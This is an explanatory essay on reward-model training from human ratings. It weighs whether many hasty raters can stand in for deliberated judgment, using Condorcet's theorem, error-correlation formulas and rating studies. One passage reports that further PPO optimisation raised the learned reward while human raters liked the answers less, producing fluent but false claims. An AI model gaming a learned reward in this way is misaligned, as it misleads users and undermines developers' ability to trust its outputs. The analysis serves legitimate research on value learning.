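# Many Quick Ratings or Few Deliberated Judgments as a Basis for Value Learning

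## Quick ratings, considered judgments and reward models

Companies that build AI systems often train them on human ratings. They show people two answers from a language model (a program that generates text), ask which is better, and adjust the model to give more answers of the kind people chose. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is the dominant form of value learning, the attempt to have a machine infer what people value from their judgments instead of from rules that a programmer writes down. Most of these ratings take between a few seconds and a few minutes. Some defend the practice by arguing that the errors of many hasty raters cancel out, so their average comes close to what people would judge after reflection. Critics reply that hurried people tend to err in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove the errors they share.

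*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a study of methods for learning from ratings, includes two answers to the question "Who made Berlin?" The first is a single sentence crediting the German people. The second describes tribes named Tubal and Jabal around 2300 BC, then Celts who founded the city, then a Roman conquest and the name "Berlinium". A rater with thirty seconds may well pick the second answer because it is confident and detailed. With thirty minutes and an encyclopaedia, the same rater would find that Berlin is a medieval town which Rome never ruled, and would switch to the first answer, which is nearly empty but not misleading. This change of mind is hypothetical, since no one timed a rater on this pair, but the human raters in the study did prefer the longer answer 62% of the time and the one with a list 69% of the time.

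A training set usually holds one verdict on such a pair, and a quick verdict is far cheaper than a slow one. The question for training is whether enough quick verdicts can replace the slow one.

### From preference pairs to a reward model

Developers ask raters to compare answers because nobody knows how to write down a formula for a good one. Telling a good answer from a bad one is also far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the one the rater preferred. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the rater prefers it, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers commonly reduce this to A or B before training.

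From a large stock of pairs they then train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward r. The link between rewards and choices is a statistical model from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a family of openly available reward models:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

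σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, the predicted chance of preferring A is 50%. If A's reward is one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is two points higher, 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, which means minimising −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. The predictions depend only on the difference between rewards, so adding ten points to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them.

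Suppose that 62 of 100 quick raters choose the long answer in the Berlin pair. The formula's best-fitting gap is then 0.49 points in favour of the long answer. If only 30 of the same 100 still choose it after checking the facts, the gap becomes 0.85 points in favour of the short one. The formula has no term for the time a rater took. Ten thousand more quick ratings like the first hundred would give a very precise estimate near 0.49, but would not bring it closer to the second figure.

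In the last stage, the developers train the language model against the learned score. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), raises the average reward of the model's answers minus a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the model unchanged, draws n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. Another common shortcut, direct preference optimisation, fits the language model to the pairs through the same Bradley-Terry formula and skips the separate reward model. In the experiments of Dubois and colleagues, raters preferred the model's answers to those of a reference model 44% of the time before PPO on real human ratings and 55% of the time after it. With further optimisation, the learned score kept rising, but raters liked the answers less. The trained model's answer about Berlin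 was also long and fluent, but it wrongly named Otto von Bismarck as the city's mayor.

All this assumes that each rater has a preference about the answers, that the task captures it, and that aggregation recovers the true signal where raters disagree. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), who spell out these assumptions in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept them as a fair approximation where one answer is clearly better. They doubt that the assumptions hold for unfamiliar or value-laden questions, where people often form an opinion on the spot. They also list time pressure among the things that push raters towards snap judgments.

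### How long a rating takes and what it costs

A quick rating is a judgment made in seconds or a few minutes, without research or discussion. A deliberated judgment comes after extended thought, fact-checking or discussion. Nearly all published figures for preference data are for quick ratings.

AlpacaFarm (2023) paid crowdworkers $0.25 per pair and told them that a pair would usually take no more than a minute. The median worker earned $21 an hour, which implies about 43 seconds per pair. Median times were similar in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), where 21 evaluators judged 100 items for harmlessness and 100 for helpfulness, taking 48 and 47 seconds respectively, excluding idle pauses. Longer material takes more time. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) needed 419 seconds to say which of two long answers to a deliberately hard question they preferred,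 and presumably spent most of that time reading.

The Skywork labels fall between quick ratings and deliberated judgments. Each took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70, but the protocol required annotators to check factual claims with a search engine and to have an AI model run any code. Fewer than 20 people did the work, at 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months.

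Commercial raters often have less freedom than this. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *How is Data Work for AI Counted (and accounted for)* reports that client and vendor agree in advance on an average handling time for each type of task. In 2023, contractors checking answers from Google's chatbot Bard had deadlines as short as three minutes, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in OSnews's *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they're overworked*. Under their guidelines, they were to rely on what they knew or on a quick web search: "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." One of the training examples was a recommended dose of the blood pressure drug lisinopril, according to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*.

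*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found that more than half of those who work to an estimated time per task thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. Median pay was $15 an hour. The sample came through union networks and social media, and it mixes preference raters with search raters, content moderators and others. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) acknowledges that direct evidence about preference raters' working conditions remains limited.

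At AlpacaFarm's rate of $21 an hour, thirty minutes of a rater's time would cost $10.50, or 42 times the price of one quick rating. Skilled labour costs more. The median rate advertised on the commercial job board AITraining.jobs was $50 an hour on December 5, 2026, or $25 for half an hour (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, 2026). Some developers pay for hours of work on a single item. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a project at the data company Mercor in which several hundred people wrote sample questions, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of criteria for what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the result.

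### How far AI labels have replaced human ones

As of 2026, AI models do much of the rating, though the leading companies have not made public how much they do for the newest models. Lambert reports that AI-written text has largely replaced human-written text in the example answers that models imitate. For preference data, Lambert notes that academic studies find AI labels do about as well as human ones, but that the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

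Price explains much of the shift. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates, from the labour bill of an earlier collection, that commissioning human-labelled data again would cost about $1.30 per example. An AI-labelled example cost one to two cents, including generating the conversation, so $1,000 buys 769 human examples or, for helpfulness data, nearly 100,000 AI ones. Across three small models, training on AI labels worked at least as well as training on human ones at every matched budget up to $1,000. Human data caught up only at $13,000, and then only on helpfulness and for two of the three models. However, an AI model judged these comparisons. It agreed with two human checkers about as often as they agreed with each other, which is reassuring about its competence but less so about whether it shares preferences with the AI that labelled the data.

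The two kinds of label can also be combined. The Skywork team had people verify fewer than 500,000 pairs and left tens of millions to automatic curation. When they relabelled the verified pairs by other methods, AI models alone matched the verified label on 75% of objective questions and 63% of subjective ones. People working without AI tools matched it on 81% and 76%, and AI models given similar human-verified examples matched it on 93% and 84%. So a modest number of careful human labels can guide a much larger number of automatic ones, but any mistakes in the careful labels carry over.

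### What Rawls meant by a considered judgment

Saying that quick ratings fall short requires a standard to compare them with. The best-known one comes from the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 paper *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*. Rawls wanted to test moral principles against judgments, much as a scientist tests a theory against observations, so he had to say which judgments count. They must come from competent judges, meaning people of at least normal intelligence who know the relevant facts, weigh reasons with an open mind, allow for their own prejudices, and can imagine the interests at stake as if they were their own. A judgment from such a person counts as considered only if it also meets seven conditions.

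1. The judge will not suffer for deciding one way rather than the other.
2. The judge has no immediate personal gain to expect from the decision.
3. The case is an actual conflict of interests, not a hypothetical one, and preferably of a familiar and not especially difficult kind.
4. A careful inquiry into the facts has come first, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side.
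5. The judge feels certain. Rawls means the feeling, and distinguishes it from certainty as a relation between a claim and its evidence.
6. The judgment is stable: competent judges decide similar cases the same way at other times and places.
7. The judgment is intuitive with respect to ethical principles, meaning that the judge did not reach it by consciously applying them.

Rawls's seventh condition, that a judgment be intuitive, restricts where the judgment comes from but not how long it takes. It therefore doesn't favor thirty-second ratings, even though "intuitive" means fast in psychology and everyday speech. Rawls explicitly distinguishes "intuitive" from "impulsive" and "instinctive". An intuitive judgment in his sense may follow a thorough inquiry, reflection on what each decision would lead to, or even the use of a common-sense rule, such as that promises ought to be kept. It may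 not come from systematically applying an ethical theory, because a verdict reached by applying a principle cannot serve as independent evidence for that principle.

Ordinary ratings do badly on several of the seven. Bard's written guidelines waived the fourth. Ratings also meet the first less securely than they seem to, because employers often monitor agreement. The AlpacaFarm researchers admitted only workers who agreed with the researchers' own labels, and later dropped one whose choices matched those of the AI model GPT-4 only about half the time. That may be sensible quality control, but it gives raters something to lose by making an unpopular choice. On stability, a single AlpacaFarm rater agreed with the majority of three others 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Haste may not be the cause of the disagreement, since people also differ in taste.

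Rawls was writing about conflicts between people's interests, whereas the origins of Berlin are a factual matter. His requirements that a judgment be stable and follow inquiry into the facts carry over easily to factual questions, but his ban on applying principles does not obviously carry over.

### Slow, expert and considered judgments

Discussions of rating quality often conflate three properties that don't always occur together. One is slowness, which means only that a judgment took a long time. The evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* gave their verdict in under a minute and then spent about five more explaining it aloud, which made each item slow without adding any fact-checking. A judgment that takes seven minutes because the evaluator is reading two long answers is also slow, but it isn't deliberated in any strong sense.

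Expertise is a property of the judge, however long the judgment takes. A pharmacist may see in ten seconds that a dose of lisinopril is wrong, and that quick rating is still an expert one. A layperson who spends half an hour with the package leaflet gives a deliberated judgment without being an expert, and might still miss an interaction with another drug. Rawls's competent judge must know the facts of the case and have ordinary intelligence, but does not need professional training.

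A considered judgment must meet a normative standard, which neither time nor expertise guarantees. If a specialist spends a day comparing two answers about a product but owns shares in the company that makes it, their judgment fails the second condition. Grading criteria, such as those professionals write for Mercor, create a subtler difficulty. When a rater scores answers by working through a list of criteria, the score comes from consciously applying principles. Such scores may be excellent training data, but they cannot show that the criteria are right. To check that, someone has to judge some answers without using the criteria. In practice, a deliberated judgment is the closest approximation to a considered one that a developer can buy, and experiments can compare it with quick ratings.

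### Random and shared error

Averaging over more raters reduces random error, the part of each rater's error that is unrelated to other raters' errors. It does not reduce shared error, the part that raters have in common, such as a preference for long answers.

The classic defence of quick ratings, Condorcet's jury theorem, needs raters' errors to be more noise than bias. Practitioners tend to assume that they are. A Manning book chapter on synthetic data, for example, gives the rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but low in bias, while AI labels are low in noise but biased. There is some evidence against the claim about human labels. Ghafouri and colleagues took two sets of human ratings and removed the raters who answered inconsistently. The majority verdict on whether an answer was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point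 scale. They conclude that the inconsistency leans in a particular direction, although the result does not isolate haste as the cause.

Standard quality checks can easily miss an error of this kind. Dubois and colleagues measured the bias of their simulated raters by comparing the simulated majority with the majority of four human raters. On that measure the humans' bias is zero by definition, so it would have been zero even if all four had voted for "Berlinium".

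## When averaging cancels error and when it does not

The idea that many quick verdicts can stand in for a slow one has solid mathematical support. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem showing that, under certain conditions, a majority can be far more reliable than any of its voters. Statisticians have a similar result for averages of numerical estimates. Both results are accepted, but people dispute whether hurried raters meet the conditions.

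### Condorcet's theorem

Suppose a question has two possible answers, exactly one of them correct, and an odd number of people vote on it. Each person votes correctly with the same probability p, which is greater than one half. The errors are independent, so learning that one voter got it wrong tells you nothing about the others. Then the majority becomes more likely to be right each time two voters join, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. For n voters that chance is

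P(majority is right) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), summed over k from (n+1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick the k voters who are right.

If 11 quick raters judge independently and each is right 65% of the time, their majority is right 85.1% of the time, about as often as one deliberator who is right 85% of the time. The majority is right 72% of the time with three such raters, 76% with five, and 99.9% with 101.

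Adding raters can make a majority verdict more accurate. Suppose one rater is right 65% of the time and two more with the same accuracy join. They change the verdict only if both disagree with the first rater. They correct a wrong verdict with probability 0.35 × 0.65², or 14.8%, and overturn a right one with probability 0.65 × 0.35², or 8.0%, so accuracy rises by 6.8 points to 71.8%. In a larger group, two new raters can change the verdict only when the existing majority is a single vote, but corrections still outnumber new errors by p to 1 − p, where p is each rater's accuracy, or 65 to 35 here.

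The majority's approach to certainty follows from the law of large numbers. As votes accumulate, the share of correct votes settles near p, the probability that each vote is correct, so the majority is eventually correct if p is above one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares the voters to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

A large enough group can be reliable even if each rater is barely better than chance. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate that if 100,000 voters are each right 51% of the time, the majority would be correct with a probability of about 0.99999999987. As a rough rule, a group's reliability depends on each member's lead over chance multiplied by the square root of the number of members. If the lead halves, the group must be four times as large to be equally reliable, so it takes about 45 raters at 57.5% accuracy to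 match 11 at 65%. Since quick ratings cost much less than slow ones, collecting many of them looks like a good choice.

### Averages of numerical estimates

When raters give scores instead of votes, the corresponding principle goes back to the statistician Francis Galton in 1907. If many people independently estimate a quantity, their average converges on the true value. Write each estimate as the true value plus an error, and suppose the errors average zero and have variance σ² (the variance is the mean squared distance from the average). The sum of n independent errors has variance nσ², because the product of two different raters' errors is zero on average and drops out. Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves

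variance of the average = σ²/n.

Averaging divides the typical error by the square root of the number of raters. If single raters miss by about 20 points on a 100-point scale, the average of 11 misses by about 6 and the average of 100 by about 2. Overestimates and underestimates offset each other, and with more raters, the errors are less likely to lean the same way by chance.

This derivation requires a finite variance, which some kinds of estimate may not have. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, finds that experts' percentage errors have very fat tails, with enormous misses common enough to make convergence problematic. Ratings on a 100-point scale do have a finite variance, because no rating can miss by more than 100 points. But the derivation also requires that errors average zero and are uncorrelated, and a bounded scale doesn't guarantee either condition.

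### The argument for quick ratings

To get from these results to a defence of quick ratings takes three premises.

1. Quick raters do better than chance on every kind of item.
2. Their errors are independent.
3. As more raters join, their average converges on considered judgment, and not on the population's typical hasty judgment.

If the premises of competence, independence and convergence all hold, a developer can reach any desired accuracy by buying more quick ratings, and deliberation is only another way to spend the same money.

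### Competence, and the items that mislead

If each rater is right less than half the time, Condorcet's theorem implies that adding raters makes a correct majority less likely. Shapley and Grofman state in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy* that the probability of a correct majority then falls with every addition and tends to zero. With eleven raters who are each right 35% of the time, the majority is right only 15% of the time.

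An item is misleading if a typical quick rater is more likely to be wrong than right on it, and on such items a larger crowd makes a wrong verdict more likely. The two answers about who made Berlin could be an example. Suppose again that 62 of every 100 quick raters choose the long, confident and false answer. A majority of 11 raters would then choose it 80% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 99% of the time.

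Even if quick raters are right more often than not overall, their majority vote can be less accurate than a single rater. Dietrich and Spiekermann give an example in which half the problems are easy, with each voter right 99% of the time, and half are slightly misleading, with each voter right 49% of the time. A voter picked at random is right 74% of the time. The majority vote of a very large group is right on the easy problems and wrong on the misleading ones, so it is right only 50% of the time. With 10,001 voters, its accuracy has already fallen to about 51%.

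A milder example is closer to what a developer might face. Suppose quick raters are right 75% of the time on 80% of items and 35% of the time on the other 20%, and that they err independently on any given item.

| Raters | Right on ordinary items | Right on misleading items | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 35.0% | 67.0% |
| 3 | 84.4% | 28.2% | 73.1% |
| 11 | 96.6% | 14.9% | 80.2% |
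| 19 | 99.1% | 8.7% | 81.0% |
| 101 | 100.0% | 0.1% | 80.0% |

Accuracy climbs quickly at first, because the gains on ordinary items outweigh the losses on misleading ones. It peaks at 81.0% with 19 raters. Beyond that, the majority is already right on almost all the ordinary items but keeps getting worse on the misleading ones, so overall accuracy falls back towards 80%. One deliberator who is right 85% of the time is therefore more accurate than a crowd of any size. Accuracy of 90% on the ordinary items and 65% on the misleading ones would be enough to reach that figure. Three such deliberators, voting independently, would reach 92%, because each is more likely to be right than wrong on both kinds of item.

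A developer who knew only that single raters score 67% and assumed that raters' errors were always independent would expect 88% from 11 raters and nearly 100% from 101. Results from the first few added raters would seem to confirm this.

Dietrich and Spiekermann's own theorem covers cases like these. They assume that voters err independently once the problem is fixed, and they replace Condorcet's competence condition with a weaker one: a voter's chance of being right on a randomly chosen problem is at least as likely to exceed one half by any given amount as to fall short by the same amount. Under these assumptions a larger majority is never less reliable than a smaller one, but it does not become infallible. Its accuracy tends to

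P(problem is easy) + ½ P(problem is neutral),

where an easy problem is one on which p exceeds one half, and a neutral one has p equal to one half. Large crowds are fallible, in other words, but better than small groups. The example in the table breaks the competence condition, since raters fall 15 points short of one half on a fifth of the items and never exceed it by exactly 15. That is why accuracy overshoots its limit and then declines. If the raters were right 65% of the time on ordinary items, the condition would hold, and accuracy would climb from 59% towards 80% without overshooting. Either way the limit is the share of items that aren't misleading.

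Defenders of quick ratings can also make a better argument from this limit than from average competence. A very large crowd is more accurate than a deliberator who is right 85% of the time whenever fewer than 15% of items are misleading. If only 10% were misleading in the example above, 11 quick raters would score 88%. So quick ratings may still be more accurate even if the competence premise is false. That depends on whether misleading items are more common than a deliberator's mistakes, which we can't determine by mathematics alone.

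In the toy example, the developer could find the misleading items and reverse their verdicts. With enough votes on each item, the ordinary ones show majorities of about 75 to 25 and the misleading ones about 65 to 35, so someone who knew both figures could tell them apart. Real items don't fall into two such groups. A 65 to 35 vote may come from a misleading item or from one that is difficult but not misleading, and reversing every narrow majority would make the verdicts on the difficult items wrong.

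### Independence, and the errors raters share

Raters usually work alone and rarely see each other's answers, but this doesn't make their errors independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, votes that have no effect on one another are still correlated if they have a common cause, such as shared evidence, a shared perspective, or a distraction like heat or noise. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks its economic advisers separately, towards the end of 2007, whether a recession is coming. If the published evidence wrongly suggests that the banks are healthy, most reasonable advisers will be wrong, even if they never talk to each other. Preference raters also share possible causes of error, since they read the same two answers on the same screen under the same guidelines, and often to the same deadline.

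Suppose every rater's error has variance σ², and any two raters' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum now has two parts: n terms of σ², one for each rater, and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of raters. Dividing by n² gives

variance of the average = (1/n²) [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

When ρ = 0, this reduces to the earlier σ²/n. When ρ is positive, adding raters shrinks the second term inside the brackets but not the first. So ρσ² of each rater's variance is shared error, and (1 − ρ)σ² is random error.

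To find how many independent raters would do as well, set σ²/m equal to this variance and solve for m:

effective number of raters = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), which never exceeds 1/ρ.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked this out for a decision maker who consults several experts, and noted that the upper bounds tend to be remarkably low. Survey statisticians use the same expression to allow for people in a sample who resemble each other, and usually credit it to Leslie Kish, author of the textbook *Survey Sampling* (1965).

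| Error correlation ρ | 3 raters | 11 raters | 100 raters | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 11 | 100 | none |
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Even a small correlation between raters' errors greatly reduces the benefit of averaging. At ρ = 0.1, a hundred raters give about the same precision as nine independent ones, and adding a million more would be equivalent to adding less than one more independent rater.

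The effective number of raters is easy to misread because it counts raters of the same quality as those in the crowd. Suppose shared error and random error each have a variance of 100. Then ρ is 0.5 and the effective number can't exceed two. If the variance of random error rises to 900, ρ drops to 0.1 and the ceiling rises to ten, but each of those ten raters is much less accurate. The average of a huge crowd has an error variance of 100 in both cases. A low correlation among hurried raters is therefore no evidence that they share little error, since a lot of random error also lowers the correlation.

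#### Saving independence at the cost of competence

Independence becomes plausible again if each item is treated separately, with the item, the guidelines and every other common cause held fixed, because nothing then remains to link one rater's error to another's. Dietrich and Spiekermann base their theorem on this approach. But raters must then be competent, meaning more likely to be right than wrong, under each set of circumstances, including those that mislead nearly everyone. The more common causes are fixed, the more likely it becomes that some combination of them leaves raters' chance of being right below one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension between the two assumptions. Each is believable by itself, but they are almost never both justified on realistic questions.

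In the example with 75% and 35%, raters err independently on any one item. Across items, their errors have a correlation of 0.12, because a wrong answer from one rater makes it more likely that the item is a misleading one. This can be described equally well as a failure of competence on some items or a failure of independence across all of them. The argument for quick ratings needs competence and independence to hold at the same level of detail, and they don't.

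#### How much correlation a crowd can bear

A group can still judge well when its members' errors are correlated. Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 that a majority vote still becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, if the average correlation between votes is small enough. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) extends this to many voting rules and to numerical averages, provided the average covariance between voters shrinks towards zero as the group grows. (Covariance is correlation multiplied by the size of the two errors.) Ladha also showed, in 1993, that a majority of interchangeable voters can be right more often than a single voter even if their votes are correlated, a result that Dietrich and Spiekermann later generalised.

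The condition is realistic where people share errors only with their own circle. If a hundred raters come from ten firms of ten, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4 within a firm and none between firms, each firm's raters are worth about 2.2 independent ones. The whole crowd is then worth about 22, and each additional firm adds another 2.2. If the same correlation held between all hundred raters, they would be worth only about 2.5. Developers can therefore reduce errors that come from a firm's habits or a region's schooling by recruiting raters from different places and training them differently. This can't remove errors caused by the answers themselves, such as believing a false claim because it is written confidently, since every new rater reads the same prose.

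Another of Pivato's results favours quick ratings. If a fixed budget pays for informing the voters, a larger electorate means less information for each voter, and individual competence falls. The majority still converges on the right answer as long as competence doesn't fall too fast. If votes are independent, a rough rule from Condorcet's theorem is that each voter's lead over chance must shrink more slowly than one over the square root of the number of voters. The lead must also stay positive, so the result doesn't cover misleading items, on which voters do no better than chance.

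#### Measured correlations

Studies have found high correlations among human experts' judgments. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) model the sources of these correlations and find that the most important is overlap in the available information. When the clues all point the same way, people who use different clues still reach the same view. In one of the earlier studies they cite, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine were each given the same five pieces of information and forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in a year. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. In other studies, correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

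These are correlations between judgments, though, and not between errors. Accurate judges agree because they are accurate, so it would be wrong to put 0.60 into the formula above as if it were ρ. A related formula by Robin Hogarth does take the correlation between judgments. It predicts how well an average of n judges tracks the truth:

correlation of the average with the truth = r √(n / (1 + (n − 1)c)),

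where r is the typical judge's correlation with the truth and c is the typical correlation between two judges. With c = 0.60, averaging three judges improves on one by 17%, averaging all thirteen by 26%, and averaging infinitely many by 29%. Most of the benefit of a crowd comes from its first few members.

In Broomell and Budescu's model, adding a judge typically improves the result more than giving the existing judges another clue, which supports using large crowds of lightly informed people. But they assume judges whose errors average zero, so the model leaves out the systematic errors that critics of quick ratings worry about.

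*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) is the most detailed recent measurement of correlated error among AI judges. It tested nine language models from seven developers on 1,000 items from each of three collections. In two collections, the models said whether a statement follows from a given text, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they picked the more plausible of two explanations. A model was counted as wrong if it disagreed with the most common label among 100 people. On the main collection, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Nine models were therefore worth 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar models could exceed 2.6. On the other two collections, the nine models were worth 2.4 and 2.5 votes.

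If the models had erred independently, their majority would have been right about 94% of the time on the main collection. It was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model scored 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Errors can coincide just because some items are harder than others. To measure this effect, Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, judged by how far the human labels disagreed. The average correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty of that sort explains only a small part of the original correlation. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between actual accuracy and the accuracy expected under independence, apart from one unstable method that did better on one data set and worse than a plain majority on another.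 When the models reasoned step by step before voting, the correlation between their errors rose to 0.46.

Even when all nine models agreed, they were also wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent voters of the same quality. Aggregation can work well even when advisers disagree. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time have a correct majority in more than 99.999% of cases, yet at least two of them dissent from the rest 61% of the time. A developer who judges ratings by how well the raters agree may therefore prefer raters who share errors to independent ones.

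People did better than models on Kohli's measure. Ten human labels were worth 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 independent ones on the three collections. This implies error correlations of about 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16, at which any number of human labels would be worth at most roughly 12, 8 and 6 independent ones. If quick preference raters resembled these annotators, 11 of them would be worth about five independent raters, which would be a tolerable loss.

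The human estimate is limited, however, because Kohli drew ten labels for each item from the pool of 100 instead of following the same ten people across items. This treats the annotators as interchangeable, so the calculation can't detect whether people with the same background or training err together more than others do. If they do, a developer who hires from one such group could face a higher correlation than the one estimated from the pool.

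The more serious weakness is that the correct answer was defined as the most common label among the same 100 people. If 70 of them fell for a misleading item, their answer counted as correct and the 30 who saw through it counted as wrong. When an item has only two options, the majority is therefore right by definition, and no item can register as misleading. The estimate measures how far minorities err together but does not capture errors that most people share. The same standard may also count a model as wrong when it is right and the crowd is wrong. Kohli could check this for the models with a set of preference pairs whose correct answers did not come from a crowd, and on those pairs nine models were worth only 2.0 votes. There was no such check for the people.

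Even a perfect measurement of ρ would not show whether the majority of a large crowd will be right. The raters in the 75% and 35% example had an error correlation of 0.12. Raters who are right 83% of the time on half the items and 51% on the rest would also score 67% individually, with the same error correlation and the same ceiling of 8.6 effective raters. With 101 raters, the two crowds do about equally well, at 80% and 79%. With 10,001, the first is still at 80%, but the second reaches 99%, because its raters are right more often than not on every item. The effective number of raters measures how precisely the share of votes reflects the truth on average. Whether the majority ends up right depends on whether the chance of a correct rating on each item is above or below one half, which a single average correlation doesn't show.

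### What the average converges on

By the law of large numbers, the average of many ratings converges on the mean judgment of the population the raters come from, which is not necessarily the truth. If the raters judge in forty seconds, the average converges on the mean forty-second judgment. Using it to estimate considered judgment requires assuming that the two coincide.

Suppose people would give the long answer about Berlin 20 points out of 100 after checking it, but give it 65 on average at first sight, with individual ratings scattered by about 20 points. A single quick rater then typically misses the checked score by 49 points (the square root of 45² + 20²), and the average of a hundred misses it by 45. The extra 99 raters remove nearly all the random error but barely reduce the total error. They also make the result look trustworthy, since a conventional 95% confidence interval would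 run from about 61 to 69, well above 20.

The convergence premise also faces a philosophical objection. Condorcet's theorem presupposes a correct answer independent of the vote, and many of the comparisons that raters make seem to have none. If one person likes a brisk answer and another a chatty one, neither is mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that judgments of taste may lack any fact that makes them correct, but it says the theorem doesn't need metaphysically ambitious moral facts. A standard that people construct is enough, provided it is in place before the vote. Considered judgment meets this condition, because what people would conclude after a proper inquiry doesn't depend on how many quick raters a developer hires.

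Defenders of quick ratings have a good argument on matters of pure taste. If an answer is better only because people like it, and they would like it just as much after reflection, then the typical quick judgment is the right target, and averaging estimates it well. This argument applies better to tone and length than to facts, medical advice or moral questions, and it fails even on taste if people regret their first impressions.

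Averaging also doesn't correct for an unclear question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions presidential elections, where voters may be deciding who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. "Which answer is better?" is similarly ambiguous. A developer may mean the more accurate answer, while raters short of time choose the one that reads better. Their votes could then be competent and independent, yet converge precisely on which answer reads better instead of which is more accurate.

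The best defence of quick ratings is that their average can be closer to considered judgment than a single deliberated rating, even though it converges on the wrong value. Deliberators also vary, and a developer who pays for slow judgments can usually afford only one or a few per item. Suppose the considered score of an answer is 40. Quick raters average 50 with a standard deviation of 20, and deliberators average 40 with a standard deviation of 15. The typical error is then 15 points for one deliberator, 12 for the average of eleven quick raters, and just over 10 for the average of a hundred. Three independent deliberators do better than any number of quick raters, because the typical error of their average is less than 9 points, while the quick raters' bias keeps theirs above 10.

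A large enough crowd of quick raters can be more accurate than one deliberating rater if the error the crowd shares on an item is smaller than the scatter in the deliberating rater's judgments. If the shared error is larger, no number of quick raters is enough. A developer can estimate the scatter of quick raters from their ratings alone, but estimating their shared error requires some judgments of the same items from people who took their time.

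## How haste can produce random errors or shared ones

A hurried rater may weigh too little evidence, which produces random error, or only what everyone notices first, which produces shared error. The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain how long choices take and how often they are wrong, covers both cases.

### The drift-diffusion model

In this model, a person choosing between two options takes in noisy bits of evidence one at a time and keeps a running total of how far they favour one option over the other. The person chooses when the total reaches a threshold. For example, a rater reading the long answer about Berlin might find the name "Berlinium" suspicious and then the precise date reassuring.

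The total x starts at zero and changes according to

dx = v dt + dW.

The drift v is the average rate at which evidence for the right answer comes in, and dW is random noise with a variance of 1 per unit of time. The person answers correctly if x reaches +a before −a. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give the two results that matter most here:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

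mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(av),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The model descends from a statistical test that Abraham Wald and George Barnard developed independently in the 1940s, for deciding between two hypotheses while the data are still arriving. Bogacz and colleagues explain that, for a given accuracy, no other procedure reaches a decision faster on average.

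### Haste as a lower threshold

In the model, time pressure lowers the threshold, so the person settles for less evidence. *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay* (Chen and Krajbich, 2018) cites a large body of research in which time pressure narrows the thresholds without changing the drift. *A drift–diffusion decomposition of conditions that influence shallow (“good enough”) processing* reports a similar result from an experiment on understanding spoken sentences. People had lower thresholds when told to favour speed than when told to favour accuracy, whereas implausible sentence meanings lowered the drift.

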